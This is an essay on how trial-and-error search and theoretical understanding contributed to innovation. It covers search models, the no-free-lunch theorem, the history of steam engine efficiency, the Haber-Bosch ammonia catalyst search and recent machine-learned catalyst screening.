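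In the model, needing fewer tests saves time mainly when candidates are tested one at a time. If a test takes years, as a clinical trial does, the innovator may have to test many candidates at once. Testing all 100 molecules together succeeds just as often but takes 100 tests instead of about 20, so better ranking then saves money more than time. Fast tests make it worthwhile to test one molecule at a time, stop early and learn from each result. Agrawal and colleagues infer that AI and fast testing each make the other more valuable, and that better predictions may achieve little if nobody invests in laboratories.

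Agrawal and colleagues' basic model assumes that no failure ever passes the test and that the predicted probabilities are right, but neither assumption is safe. An AI that learned from past successes may be overconfident about unfamiliar molecules. If so, its ranking would be worst where new ideas are most needed. They suggest that innovators use some tests on poorly explored regions to improve the predictions, even if those tests are less likely to succeed.

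### Falling costs without understanding

For many products, including solar cells, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Random search can produce this regular curve even if engineers don't understand more each year. Muth (1986) showed this in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* with random draws from a fixed population of techniques. His theory also accounts for why many cost curves start slowly, why they fall in irregular steps and why improvement eventually ends.

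*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a single production step with current cost c. Each attempt to improve the step draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, and succeeds if the new cost is below c. This happens with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average, so each attempt lowers the cost by about c × c/2 = c²/2. As c falls, successes become both rarer and smaller. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it takes 9 attempts to bring the average cost down to a tenth and 99 to a hundredth.

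Real products have parts that affect one another. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt may change the cost of the next step along the line. In the full model, each attempt redraws the costs of d connected parts together, and the manufacturer accepts the change only if their total falls. Cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts costs by about 20 per cent, a common figure in real industries. Restating this result in terms of output requires assuming that manufacturers make attempts in proportion to what they produce.

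This is good evidence that costs can fall smoothly without understanding, but understanding may still have contributed. In the model, when γd is 3, guidance that halved the cost of every proposal would have the same effect as making eight (2³) times as many attempts. An engineer who redesigned the product so that its parts no longer affected one another would do far more. If γ is 1 and d falls from 3 to 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts costs by half instead of a fifth. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes the related criticism that the models of Muth and McNerney and colleagues leave out the exchange between science and technology. The models draw from a fixed set of possibilities, while science often adds new ones.

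### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a computer science result called the no-free-lunch theorem for search. It states that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, provided that every problem counts equally and no method tests the same candidate twice. Some writers take it to mean that no kind of guidance can be better in general than any other.

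To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible worlds. A searcher who can test two of them will find a good one in six of the eight worlds, whichever two they choose and however they use the first result to pick the second. The first result doesn't help the searcher choose the second test because, across all eight worlds, it carries no information about the other candidates.

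The theorem limits trial-and-error search as much as it limits intelligence. Starting again from the last success helps only if good variants tend to resemble other good variants, and over all possible problems they don't. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a method that always moves towards better results performs no better, averaged over all possible problems, than one that always moves towards worse results.

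He argues that a search method does well to the extent that it fits the problems it meets. He does not claim that real problems are spread evenly, but he adds that observing they are not does not show which method fits them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to supply that evidence. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. Fewer than one in 500 possible datasets can be compressed by even ten bits, but real datasets compress well. They also turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still learned useful patterns. Even untrained language models with random settings favoured simple sequences.

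Wolpert objects that earlier attempts to refute the theorem this way assume, without proving it, that the world favours simplicity. His objection is logically correct, but an innovator only needs the assumption to hold in practice, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that it holds across quite different kinds of data. The theorem therefore does not rule out general intelligence, or a single machine that guesses well in many fields. Whether skill in one field carries over to another depends on how much structure the two fields share, which somebody has to find out by trying.

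## The steam engine, 1712 to 1850

Models of search show the value of trials, guesses and tests in principle, but measuring their value in a real technology takes a long record of performance. The steam engine has such a record because mine owners paid for its coal and engineers measured how much work it did with that coal. The best engines of the early 1840s did about 18 times as much work with the same amount of coal as an average engine of 1769. John Smeaton, James Watt and the engineers of the Cornish mines made most of that gain, using quite different methods.

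### Newcomen's engine and its duty

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. A boiler filled an upright cylinder with steam at about atmospheric pressure. A valve then shut off the supply, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston. The atmosphere pushed the piston down, pulling down one end of a rocking beam and lifting the pump rods at the other. Fresh steam then broke the vacuum, the weight of the rods pulled the piston back up, and the cycle began again.

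Denis Papin, who had assisted the scientists Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, had already used condensing steam to bring down a piston in a small apparatus. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) treats Papin's device as the model for what followed, though it is unclear whether Newcomen knew of the device. The idea of spraying cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam may have come from an accident. Marten Triewald, a Swede who built Newcomen engines in England, wrote that water once broke through a flaw in a cylinder and condensed the steam far faster than cooling the outside had.

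An engine's duty is the number of pounds of water it raises by one foot per bushel of coal burned. Engineers calculated it by multiplying the weight of water in the pumps by the length of the stroke and the number of strokes, then dividing by the bushels burned. In 1769 Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines near Newcastle and found an average duty of 5.59 million, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). At that duty, an 84-pound bushel raised about eight tons of water from a depth of 300 feet, using less than 1 per cent of the coal's heat. Colliery owners had cheap coal and could tolerate the waste. Owners of copper and tin mines in Cornwall had to ship their coal from Wales, so they had much more reason to want a better engine.

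For fifty years, builders mostly enlarged the cylinder in small steps and learned by trial and error how the boiler, valves and pipes had to change with it. Their rules of thumb worked only near the sizes they had tried. In 1728 Triewald installed an engine at the Dannemora mines in Sweden with a 36-inch cylinder, almost the largest anyone had attempted. Its parts were badly matched, it kept breaking down, and the mine dismantled it in 1734.

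### Smeaton's test engine

*Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) recounts that Smeaton, a leading civil engineer, was disappointed with the Newcomen engine he built for a London waterworks in 1767. After his Newcastle survey, he built an experimental engine at his house in Yorkshire. He changed one component at a time and recorded the effect. He then used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for engines of each power.

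Nuvolari gives a duty of 9.45 million for Smeaton's improved engine of 1772. The engine Smeaton installed at a colliery near Newcastle in 1774 reached 9.1 million, against 4.6 million for the one it replaced, according to Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery*. However, the Science Museum Group's *Atmospheric Engine by John Smeaton, 1772* puts his improvement over the best earlier engine at only 25 per cent. The previous best was therefore about 7.3 million, and roughly half of Smeaton's gain over the average engine came from matching what the best builders already achieved.

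Pole thought that Smeaton had raised the engine's duty by almost half through better proportions alone. Smeaton worked by trial and error, testing cheaply on a small engine, and the results held up well enough in large ones. But he varied only the proportions of Newcomen's design, and no choice of proportions could remove its main defect, which was that every stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water.

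### Watt's condenser

Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, met this defect while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine. He too began with small changes. He tried a wooden cylinder and worked out the smallest amount of cold water that would condense the steam. But when he kept the cylinder hot, the engine lost power. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is low, so some of the injected water turned to steam in the hot cylinder and spoiled the vacuum. William Cullen, the university's professor of chemistry, had published this fact about boiling in 1756. Watt knew of Cullen's work and repeated and extended the experiments.

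James Watt understood that the engine's cylinder had to be hot to save fuel but cold to give full power. In May 1765 he realized that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

This is a very good example for the intelligence side. Watt needed few trials because he knew what was wrong, and his solution lay outside the set of designs that Smeaton later searched so carefully. But it took another eleven years to get full-size engines running. Manufacturing held them back because they needed accurately bored cylinders, which became available when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring mill in 1774. Nuvolari cites the economist F. M. Scherer's judgement that the engine would have been at least moderately successful without Wilkinson's mill, so the wait for the mill does not explain the whole delay.

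Watt's pumping engines first reached a duty of about 18 million, then 26 million once he had settled the design, but ordinary results were lower than that. According to Pole, seventeen of his engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million in 1793. Smeaton concluded that Watt's engines did about twice the duty of his own. Not all of this gain came from the condenser. Pole's list of Watt's improvements also includes using steam instead of air to press on the piston, sealing the piston with oil, and closing the steam valve before the end of the stroke.

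### Cornwall after 1811

An Act of Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mines a third of the money they saved on coal and refused to license engineers who wanted to improve the engine further. Mine owners resented both. Yet progress did not resume when the patent expired. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes a decade in which the owners, relieved that the payments had ended, neglected their engines. In 1811 most of the engines on record had a duty of around 20 million, no better than in 1793.

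That year a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on their engines, compiled by Joel Lean, a respected colleague. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's dimensions, load, strokes, coal, duty and engineer. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the first engine of what became the Cornish type. It kept Watt's condenser but used high-pressure steam. A valve cut off the steam early in the stroke, and the trapped steam expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so it did more work before it condensed. Watt had suggested expansion in 1769 but had always opposed high pressure, partly for fear of explosions. Trevithick did not patent the engine, so anyone could copy it.

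Arthur Woolf, another Cornish engineer, expanded the steam through two cylinders instead of one. In 1825 a mine called Wheal Alfred tested his design against the single-cylinder engine. Both reached a duty of about 42 million, and engineers dropped Woolf's because it cost more to build and maintain. After that they made many small changes, such as wrapping cylinders and pipes to keep in heat, improving valves and strengthening the pump rods. The Lean family, who continued the reports, noticed that duty rose with cylinder size up to about 80 inches across and then fell, which gave builders a size to aim for. Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, found that average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million since 1821, and the best from 47 million to over 100 million. The changes were so gradual that Pole could not say who had made most of them.

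Nuvolari calls this collective invention, a term the economic historian Robert Allen coined for industries in which rival firms share designs and results and build on each other's work. Cornish investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when any engine improved. Engineers worked for a fee from one job to the next, and a high published duty was good advertising. Nuvolari shows in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852.

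The economist John Conlisk's 1989 model, which Nuvolari finds consistent with the Cornish record, helps explain why sharing results could matter so much. In the model, each new plant's productivity is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the average of the k best plants already running. Progress is faster when new plants vary more, when firms build more of them, and when k is small, so that designers learn from only the very best. If engineers build 100 engines without learning from any of them, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If they instead build ten at a time and centre each batch on the best engine so far, each batch adds about 1.5 standard deviations, and ten batches add about 15. This assumes that they measure duty perfectly and that new engines keep varying as much. In Cornwall, the spread of duty widened until about 1840 and then narrowed, and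 progress stopped at around the same time.

Other historical evidence also fits this account. Duty grew fastest while copper mining was expanding and mines were ordering many new engines, which gave engineers more trials. A handful of engineers set nearly all the records for duty, but the average duty of their engines was seldom much above everyone else's. Either other engineers copied them quickly or some of the records were due to luck.

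It is hard to tell how much the *Reporter* itself contributed, because it began within a year of Trevithick's engine and shortly before a mining boom. The stagnation between 1800 and 1811 does suggest that ending the patent was not enough. Lancashire had no such publication, and its mills kept Watt's low-pressure engine for decades. They did so even though engineers widely discussed the Cornish savings from the start, as Nuvolari and Verspagen note in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800-50*. But Lancashire also had cheap coal, and its mills needed a smoother motion than the early Cornish engines could give.

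### How far to trust Lean's figures

The *Reporter* never covered every engine. Nuvolari compares it with three incomplete counts of the engines at work in Cornwall and finds that it included 52 per cent of them in 1834, 40 per cent in 1838 and 13 per cent in 1864. It also over-represented large engines. In 1834 it covered eight of the nine engines with cylinders 80 to 90 inches across, but five of the sixteen between 20 and 30 inches. Large engines tended to have a higher duty, so the published average was probably above the true average for the county.

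The measurements had errors too. Lean calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, which were not always full, and direct trials found between 4 and 13.5 per cent less water than he assumed. An engineer could also shorten an engine's stroke and gain credit for work it had not done. But a locked counter recorded the strokes, and John Taylor, who ran several large mines, said that the improvement in duty matched the fall in his coal bills. Taylor had promoted the reports, but he also paid for the coal. Errors of this size can't explain a doubling of the average, and any constant error would cancel out of the growth rate.

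Duty was also an imperfect measure of how cheaply and reliably an engine pumped, which was what owners cared about. Very high duty required a violent burst of steam at the start of each stroke, which wore out the engine and broke pump rods. By the late 1840s Cornish engineers were accepting lower duty to avoid breakdowns, and a local newspaper judged that the coal saved by raising duty above 70 million was not worth the damage. Some of the later decline in duty was therefore a sensible choice, although poorer coal and slanting mine shafts also contributed.

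### How much each step added

Between the average engine of 1769 and an engine with a duty of 100 million, the three improvements multiplied duty by about 1.7, 2.75 and 3.8. Because the steps multiply, the natural way to divide the total gain among them is by logarithms, which give equal credit for equal percentage gains. A mine owner might prefer to divide it by the coal each step saved in raising a fixed amount of water.

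| Improvement | Duty, in millions | Share of the proportional gain | Share of the coal saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's proportions | 5.6 to 9.45 | 18% | 43% |
| Watt's engine | 9.45 to 26 | 35% | 40% |
| Cornish engines | 26 to 100 | 47% | 17% |

Of every 100 bushels that an average engine burned in 1769, Smeaton's improvements saved 41, Watt's another 38 and the Cornish engineers' another 16. The later savings look small only because little coal was left to save. The proportional shares change only slightly, to 24, 33 and 43 per cent, if we use the average duty of Watt's engines in 1793 and of Cornish engines in the 1840s instead of the best. A bushel of Welsh coal weighed about 94 pounds, not 84, which makes the Cornish figures slightly too high but doesn't change the order.

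The larger problem is that Watt started from an ordinary Newcomen engine, not from Smeaton's. He had the idea of the condenser while working on a Newcomen model, seven years before Smeaton's engine of 1772. If the proportional gain is measured from an ordinary engine, Watt's share rises to 53 per cent and Smeaton's disappears. Mine owners also raised the question of which engine to compare with Watt's when they had to pay for it. Boulton and Watt calculated their royalties against old engines with a duty of 7.04 million, and Pole explains that this baseline left out Smeaton's improvements. For an engine of average duty in 1793, the payment was about two thirds higher than it would have been with Smeaton's best engine as the baseline.

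On any of these measures, trial and error and Watt's reasoning each account for a large part of the gain. Blind search cannot explain all of the Cornish share, because expansion was Watt's idea and Trevithick chose high pressure deliberately.

### What theory could have guided

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first correct analysis of how an engine gets work from heat. He showed that the work depends on heat passing from a hot body to a cold one. An engine should therefore make its steam as hot as possible, then cool it as far as possible by letting it expand. Cornish engineers had been doing much of this for twelve years, and Carnot ended his book by citing the duty of 56 million reached by an engine that Woolf had built in Cornwall. Almost nobody noticed the book at first. James Joule showed in the 1840s that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, and Rudolf Clausius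 reconciled this with Carnot's analysis in 1850. William Rankine's handbook for engineers appeared in 1859, when duty in Cornwall had already been falling for more than a decade.

Until the 1850s, most engineers thought that steam was a springy fluid that pushed the piston, and that heat was needed only to produce the steam. The accepted theory held that heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used that theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had passed 80 million about ten years earlier, but Palmer concluded that the Cornish figures must be wrong. A bad theory can be worse than no theory, because it can lead engineers to rule out the designs that work best.

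The later theory gives a limit that Palmer could have used. An engine working between a hot temperature T₁ and a cold one T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work. Nuvolari reports a calculation by the historian Donald Cardwell, who applied this limit to a Cornish engine that reached a duty of 125 million in a trial in 1835. Its higher steam pressure raised the limit from 22.8 to 31.5 per cent, a factor of about 1.4, but its duty was more than four times that of the best Watt engines. Nuvolari concludes that higher pressure mattered much less than the accumulation of small improvements. This probably understates the role of pressure, which also made expansion worthwhile and so brought engines closer to their limit. Still, an engineer could not have used the formula to work out how to wrap a cylinder or shape a valve.

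A correct theory in 1765 might have led Watt to high-pressure steam decades before Trevithick, but he would still have needed a boiler that could hold it. Thomas Savery had tried high-pressure steam in a pump around 1700, but the metalworkers of his day could not make boilers strong enough to be safe.

### The dispute over science in the Industrial Revolution

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues that science played a large part in the Industrial Revolution. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowledge of how nature behaves from knowledge of how to make things, and argues that a technique soon stops improving if nobody knows much about why it works. He also stresses habits that spread from science to workshops, such as careful measurement, controlled experiments and open publication. On this view, science could be useful even if its theory of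 heat was wrong.

Smeaton won a medal from the Royal Society for his experiments on water and wind mills, and *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes his method as a combination of craft tradition, measurement and scientific theory. Watt knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had discovered how much heat water absorbs as it turns to steam. Late in life, Watt wrote that Black's theory had not suggested his improvements to the steam engine, but that Black's example in reasoning and experiment had helped him greatly.

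Others argue that practice led theory, and the chronology supports them, since Carnot was trying to explain engines that already worked. Nuvolari, following Cardwell, adds that the physicists' concepts of power and efficiency owed a good deal to the measures Smeaton and Watt had devised for comparing engines. The Cornish engineers more than doubled average duty while holding a mistaken idea of what heat was, which counts against the claim that techniques stall without understanding. Progress did stall in the 1840s, but by then the engines were wearing themselves out, and a better theory of heat would not have made parts such as the pump rods stronger.

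The argument from scientific habits is harder to test, because almost any careful tinkering can count as science. A stricter test is whether a particular finding about nature changed what an inventor tried. Cullen's work on boiling did so for Watt by helping him see why small changes to Newcomen's engine would fail. The Cornish engineers after 1812 had a monthly table of results, but they seem to have had no comparable finding.

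## The ammonia catalyst

Cornish engineers improved the steam engine while holding a mistaken theory of heat. The chemists who first turned nitrogen from the air into ammonia on an industrial scale had a much better theory, and they used it to work out which temperatures and pressures were worth trying. The theory helped them little in choosing a catalyst, the material that speeds up the reaction, so they tested thousands of mixtures.

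Ammonia is a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, and most of it goes into fertiliser. Around 1900, the main nitrogen fertilisers were Chilean saltpetre and ammonium sulphate, a by-product of making coke. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are tightly bound in pairs that rarely react with anything.

### Finding the right temperature and pressure

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia. Ammonia also breaks back down, and the mixture reaches equilibrium when the two reactions balance. High pressure favours ammonia because four molecules become two, which take up less room. Low temperature also favours it, because the reaction gives off heat. But a cold mixture reacts too slowly to be useful, and heating it to speed up the reaction lowers the yield. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing the equilibrium, so the mixture can reach equilibrium at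 a lower temperature.

In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered the German company BASF a process for making ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron wire at atmospheric pressure. He claimed a yield of several per cent, which Appl (1997), in *The Haber-Bosch Heritage*, notes was far more than the equilibrium allows. BASF found the error and Ostwald withdrew his patent application, but nobody yet knew the correct yield.

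Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, and his assistant Gabriel van Oordt published the first useful measurement in 1905. They found about 0.012 per cent ammonia at 1,020 °C and atmospheric pressure. Thermodynamics could predict how this share would change with temperature, but the equation contained an unknown constant, so somebody had to measure at least one point. In 1906 Walther Nernst, a physical chemist in Berlin, proposed a way to calculate the constant from what later became the third law of thermodynamics. His calculation gave 0.012 per cent at only 620 °C, which implied that Haber's yield was too high.

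Both men measured again at 1,000 °C. Haber and the engineer Robert Le Rossignol found 0.0048 per cent ammonia. Nernst and his student Friedrich Jost, who worked at 50 to 70 atmospheres and converted the result to one atmosphere, found 0.0032 per cent. At a meeting in Hamburg in May 1907, Nernst called Haber's original numbers highly inaccurate and suggested that he work under pressure, because the larger yields would be easier to measure. Haber replied that Nernst had approached the equilibrium only by making ammonia, never by breaking it down, so a weak catalyst could have left his result below the true value. Nernst had used platinum, which Le Rossignol later found had little effect. In 1908 Haber and Le Rossignol published measurements at 30 atmospheres that confirmed their own figure.

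Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, shows that Haber had already discussed the effect of pressure in 1905, and that he and Nernst corrected each other. Many histories instead describe the Hamburg meeting as a humiliation that taught Haber to use pressure. Nernst later changed the hydrogen constant in his theory from 2.2 to 1.6. Haber pointed out that the new value would have raised the yield calculated in 1906 eightfold, which would have led Nernst to conclude that Haber's first estimate was too low. Nernst's theory was right, but the input data were too poor for it to replace a measurement.

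Haber and Le Rossignol's results of 1908 fit the equation log₁₀K = 2,800/T − 6.06, where K is the equilibrium constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. If the gases start as three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, the share x of ammonia at a pressure of P atmospheres is given by x/(1 − x)² = 0.325KP. These two formulas give the following yields:

| Temperature | 1 atmosphere | 30 atmospheres | 200 atmospheres |
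|---|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 0.12% | 3.3% | 16.5% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| 700 °C | 0.02% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.004% | 0.13% | 0.9% |

At atmospheric pressure, the yield was too low to be useful at any temperature where the known catalysts worked. At 200 atmospheres, about the highest pressure engineers could then build for, the yield at 600 °C was nearly 8 per cent, and a catalyst that worked 100 degrees cooler would double it. Nernst had probably assumed that the gases would pass through the reactor only once, which would waste most of them. Haber instead condensed the ammonia and sent the remaining gas back through the reactor, so a low yield per pass was acceptable as long as the reaction was fast.

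Early in 1909 Haber found that osmium, a rare metal used by light bulb makers, gave 8 per cent ammonia at 175 atmospheres. Appl puts the temperature at 600 °C, but the equilibrium concentration at that temperature and pressure is only about 7 per cent. The osmium patent, reproduced by Today in Science History, gives a more plausible 550 °C. On 2 July Haber and Le Rossignol demonstrated a working apparatus to visitors from BASF. A faulty bolt delayed the demonstration, and Carl Bosch, who later scaled up the process for industry, left before any ammonia appeared. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw it.

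### Mittasch's tests

Osmium was impractical for industrial use. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) recalled that the whole world had only a few kilograms of it, and that it evaporated as an oxide on contact with air. Haber's other good catalyst, uranium, stopped working if the gas contained traces of oxygen or water. Mittasch therefore set out to find a cheap, durable substitute.

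His team built small high-pressure reactors with removable cartridges that held about 2 grams of catalyst, so they could change samples quickly. Bosch says that 24 reactors of the final design ran day and night for years. According to Johnson, the laboratory could test 50 to 100 materials a week. The measurements of the equilibrium made these tests far more informative. At 600 °C and atmospheric pressure, even a perfect catalyst would have produced only 0.05 per cent ammonia, so a good catalyst would have been hard to tell from a mediocre one.

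Mittasch tried nearly every element in the periodic table, but he had some guidance. BASF's earlier work on sulphuric acid and on other routes to ammonia had taught its chemists that small amounts of other substances could help or ruin a catalyst. In November 1909 a sample of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in Sweden gave exceptionally good yields, although other magnetites had failed completely. Mittasch inferred that impurities in the Swedish ore were responsible, and began adding substances to iron one at a time. By January 1910 he had a mixture that performed about as well as osmium. By 1911 the team had settled on iron with a few per cent of alumina (aluminium oxide) and a little potassium.

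*Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia*, the American patent application of December 1910 by Bosch, Mittasch and colleagues, lists nearly 30 elements whose compounds improve iron as a catalyst, which they called promoters, and 11 that poison it. As little as 0.2 per cent alumina could raise the yield considerably, and the traces of poison in iron sold as pure could ruin it. The new catalyst gave more than 8 per cent ammonia for weeks. The inventors suggested several possible reasons for these effects but declined to commit to any.

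Their list of promoters was probably too long, since a broader patent gives more protection. In 1926 A. T. Larson and A. P. Brooks added 16 oxides to iron one at a time and found that only five helped under their conditions, according to an abstract in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive.

Published counts of BASF's tests disagree. Appl gives more than 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs by 1910, and Johnson gives more than 20,000 materials and mixtures within a few years. The best source for the larger number is Bosch, who led the project and said that the number of tests had grown to 20,000 "over the years". If the team kept to its early average of 2.6 runs per formula, 20,000 tests would cover about 7,700 materials.

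BASF continued the search until 1922 but found only that adding calcium helped somewhat. So perhaps two thirds of the 20,000 tests came after the team had made nearly all of the improvement.

Tests in the small reactors showed how a catalyst would perform in a factory, but not how the factory's steel would hold up. The first two larger reactor tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the steel under a microscope and found that hydrogen had entered it and removed the carbon that made it strong. After several remedies failed, he used a thin lining of soft steel to hold the gas and a strong outer jacket to withstand the pressure. Small holes in the jacket let the escaping hydrogen out before it could do damage. Diagnosing the problem saved Bosch many trials, as it had for Watt. The first plant, at Oppau on the Rhine, began production in September 1913.

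### Understanding the catalyst

Chemists worked out most of the mechanism only in the 1970s and 1980s, when they could study reactions on clean metal surfaces. Gerhard Ertl, who won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, helped lead this work. The slowest step is splitting nitrogen molecules on the iron. It happens fastest on crystal faces that expose iron atoms with seven nearest neighbours. Alumina keeps the tiny iron crystals from fusing together. Potassium probably passes electric charge to the iron, which weakens the bond between the nitrogen atoms. It probably also helps the ammonia leave the surface.

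BASF's chemists had guessed part of this in a German patent of April 1910, which Bosch quoted in his lecture. They suggested that the additives form a fine skeleton inside the metal and protect its surface, which is close to the modern explanation of alumina's role. Some details are still unsettled. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports new findings, made with the catalyst producer Clariant, on how promoters form cement-like phases and why their distribution matters.

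Much of this research aimed at a catalyst that would work at lower temperatures and therefore need less pressure, but the standard recipe has changed little. In 1997 Appl found that manufacturers were still melting Swedish magnetite with promoters, much as BASF had done. The British company ICI added cobalt in 1984, which roughly doubled the catalyst's activity per unit volume. Another variant starts from wustite, a different iron oxide. Clariant's *AmoMax™ 10* (2014) is one such product, and the company says more than 100 customers use it. Topsoe's *Optimization of time proven catalyst boosts conversion and efficiency* reports that wustite catalysts lost 30 per cent of their activity in an ageing test, against 10 per cent for magnetite, but Topsoe sells a competing catalyst.

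The biggest change came in 1990, when the engineering firm Kellogg introduced a catalyst of ruthenium on graphite, reportedly 10 to 20 times as active as iron. It works well at low pressure and is less sensitive to the ammonia that builds up around it. But ruthenium is expensive, and Appl doubted it would ever be active enough at low temperatures to eliminate the extra compression of the gases.

### Machine-learned searches

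Computers can now propose far more catalysts than Mittasch could test. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction-Network-Level Discovery of Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts via Ten-Million-Scale Generative Exploration*, trained a model to generate catalyst surfaces and used it to produce about 15 million structures for each of four molecular fragments that form during ammonia synthesis. A second model predicted how strongly a sample of these surfaces would hold each fragment, and 279 materials passed this screen for all four. When they generated a million structures or fewer per fragment, they found few such materials or none.

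The 279 included materials based on iron and ruthenium, which is reassuring, although Li and colleagues deliberately set a loose threshold. After more detailed calculations, they favoured a combination of iron and vanadium, on which nitrogen should split more easily. BASF's 1910 patent had already listed vanadium as a promoter and described a mixture with about as much vanadium as iron, although its recipe probably left the vanadium as an oxide instead of a metal. Li and colleagues' evidence comes from calculations, so a laboratory still has to make the new material and measure how much ammonia it produces.

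Other teams have gone further. *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models for autonomous crystal materials* (2026) describes an AI system that generated 30,000 structures and narrowed them to a shortlist, from which a researcher chose a compound of cobalt, vanadium and sulphur. The team made it by following the system's instructions, which confirms that the compound can exist, but this is a much easier test than making ammonia well. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used machine learning to screen ordered alloys, then made one from scandium, neodymium and ruthenium that performed well under mild conditions. Because it still needs ruthenium, cost may again be an obstacle.

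The clearest claim about saved trials comes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, where chemists were looking for a catalyst for a different process that uses electricity at room temperature. They told New Atlas that they started with 13 metals that earlier research had found promising, so they had excluded most of the periodic table before using machine learning. The 13 metals make 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations. At BASF's old pace, testing them all would have taken one and a half to just over three years. Machine learning cut the number of experiments to 28, according to Green Review's *AI adoption accelerates the discovery of green ammonia* (2025), although New Atlas reports 23. Nobody has run the other experiments, so the best combination may not be among the 28.

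No large ammonia plant is known to use a catalyst from any of these searches. UNSW (2025) said its team was beginning to deploy its catalyst in small, distributed units. Copernic Catalysts, a start-up backed by the simulation-software company Schrödinger, may be closer to the conventional industry. According to its account in Extrapolations, it is increasing production from grams to kilograms, and one of the five largest ammonia producers would compare its catalyst with existing ones in 2026. In May 2026 the company also joined a partnership to design industrial-scale plants, Faulkner (2026) reported in *SiC Systems Partners with Copernic Catalysts to Advance Green Ammonia Technology Platform*. The company would still have to show in a pilot plant that its catalyst lasts.

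### What a better theorist could have skipped in 1910

Johnson writes that the only way to find the catalyst was to make and test each possibility. That was true in 1910, but a chemist with today's theory could have skipped many of the tests. The metal must bind nitrogen strongly enough to split it but weakly enough to release it to form ammonia. Calculating the strength of that bond would have ruled out much of the periodic table. This would have saved less work than it seems, because Ostwald and Haber had both already tried iron, and chemists still needed to learn what to add to it.

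Theory could have helped there too, if chemists had used it to choose one additive that keeps the iron crystals apart and another that supplies electric charge. Without theory, they faced about 400 possible pairs of the nearly 30 promoters in the patent, or more than 3,600 mixtures if each promoter can have three different doses. Larson and Brooks found that two chemically similar oxides together did little more than either alone, so a chemist who knew why could have left out many of the pairs.

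The remaining choices depended on details that are still hard to calculate, such as the best dose, how to melt and reduce the ore, which trace poisons the iron could tolerate and whether the catalyst would last for years. A better theorist would probably have needed hundreds of tests instead of thousands, and could have stopped well before 1922. But each durability test would still have taken weeks.

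## A laboratory test of improvement without understanding

The Cornish engineers and BASF's chemists improved things they only partly understood, but historians have to infer from letters and patents how much they knew. Researchers can measure understanding in a laboratory. Since 2019, teams in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg have asked people to make a small wheel roll faster, then tested whether they understood what made it faster.

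The experiments grew out of a debate, described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, about how people came to have bows, kayaks and houses. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people plan and reason about cause and effect well enough to invent the tools they need in a new environment. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, developed by Robert Boyd, Joseph Henrich and other anthropologists, even a bow is too intricate for one person to work out. On this view, each generation copies the last, makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, often without knowing why they help.

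The two hypotheses differ on whether people's understanding of a tool should rise with its performance in a laboratory test. Understanding should rise if tools improve because people understand them better, but it can stay the same if tools improve because people keep what works.

### The wheel

Maxime Derex, a researcher in cultural evolution, ran the first experiment in Lille with Boyd and two other colleagues. Their wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 (12⁴) configurations. The wheel rolled on its axle down a pair of sloping rails, and a computer timed it over a metre.

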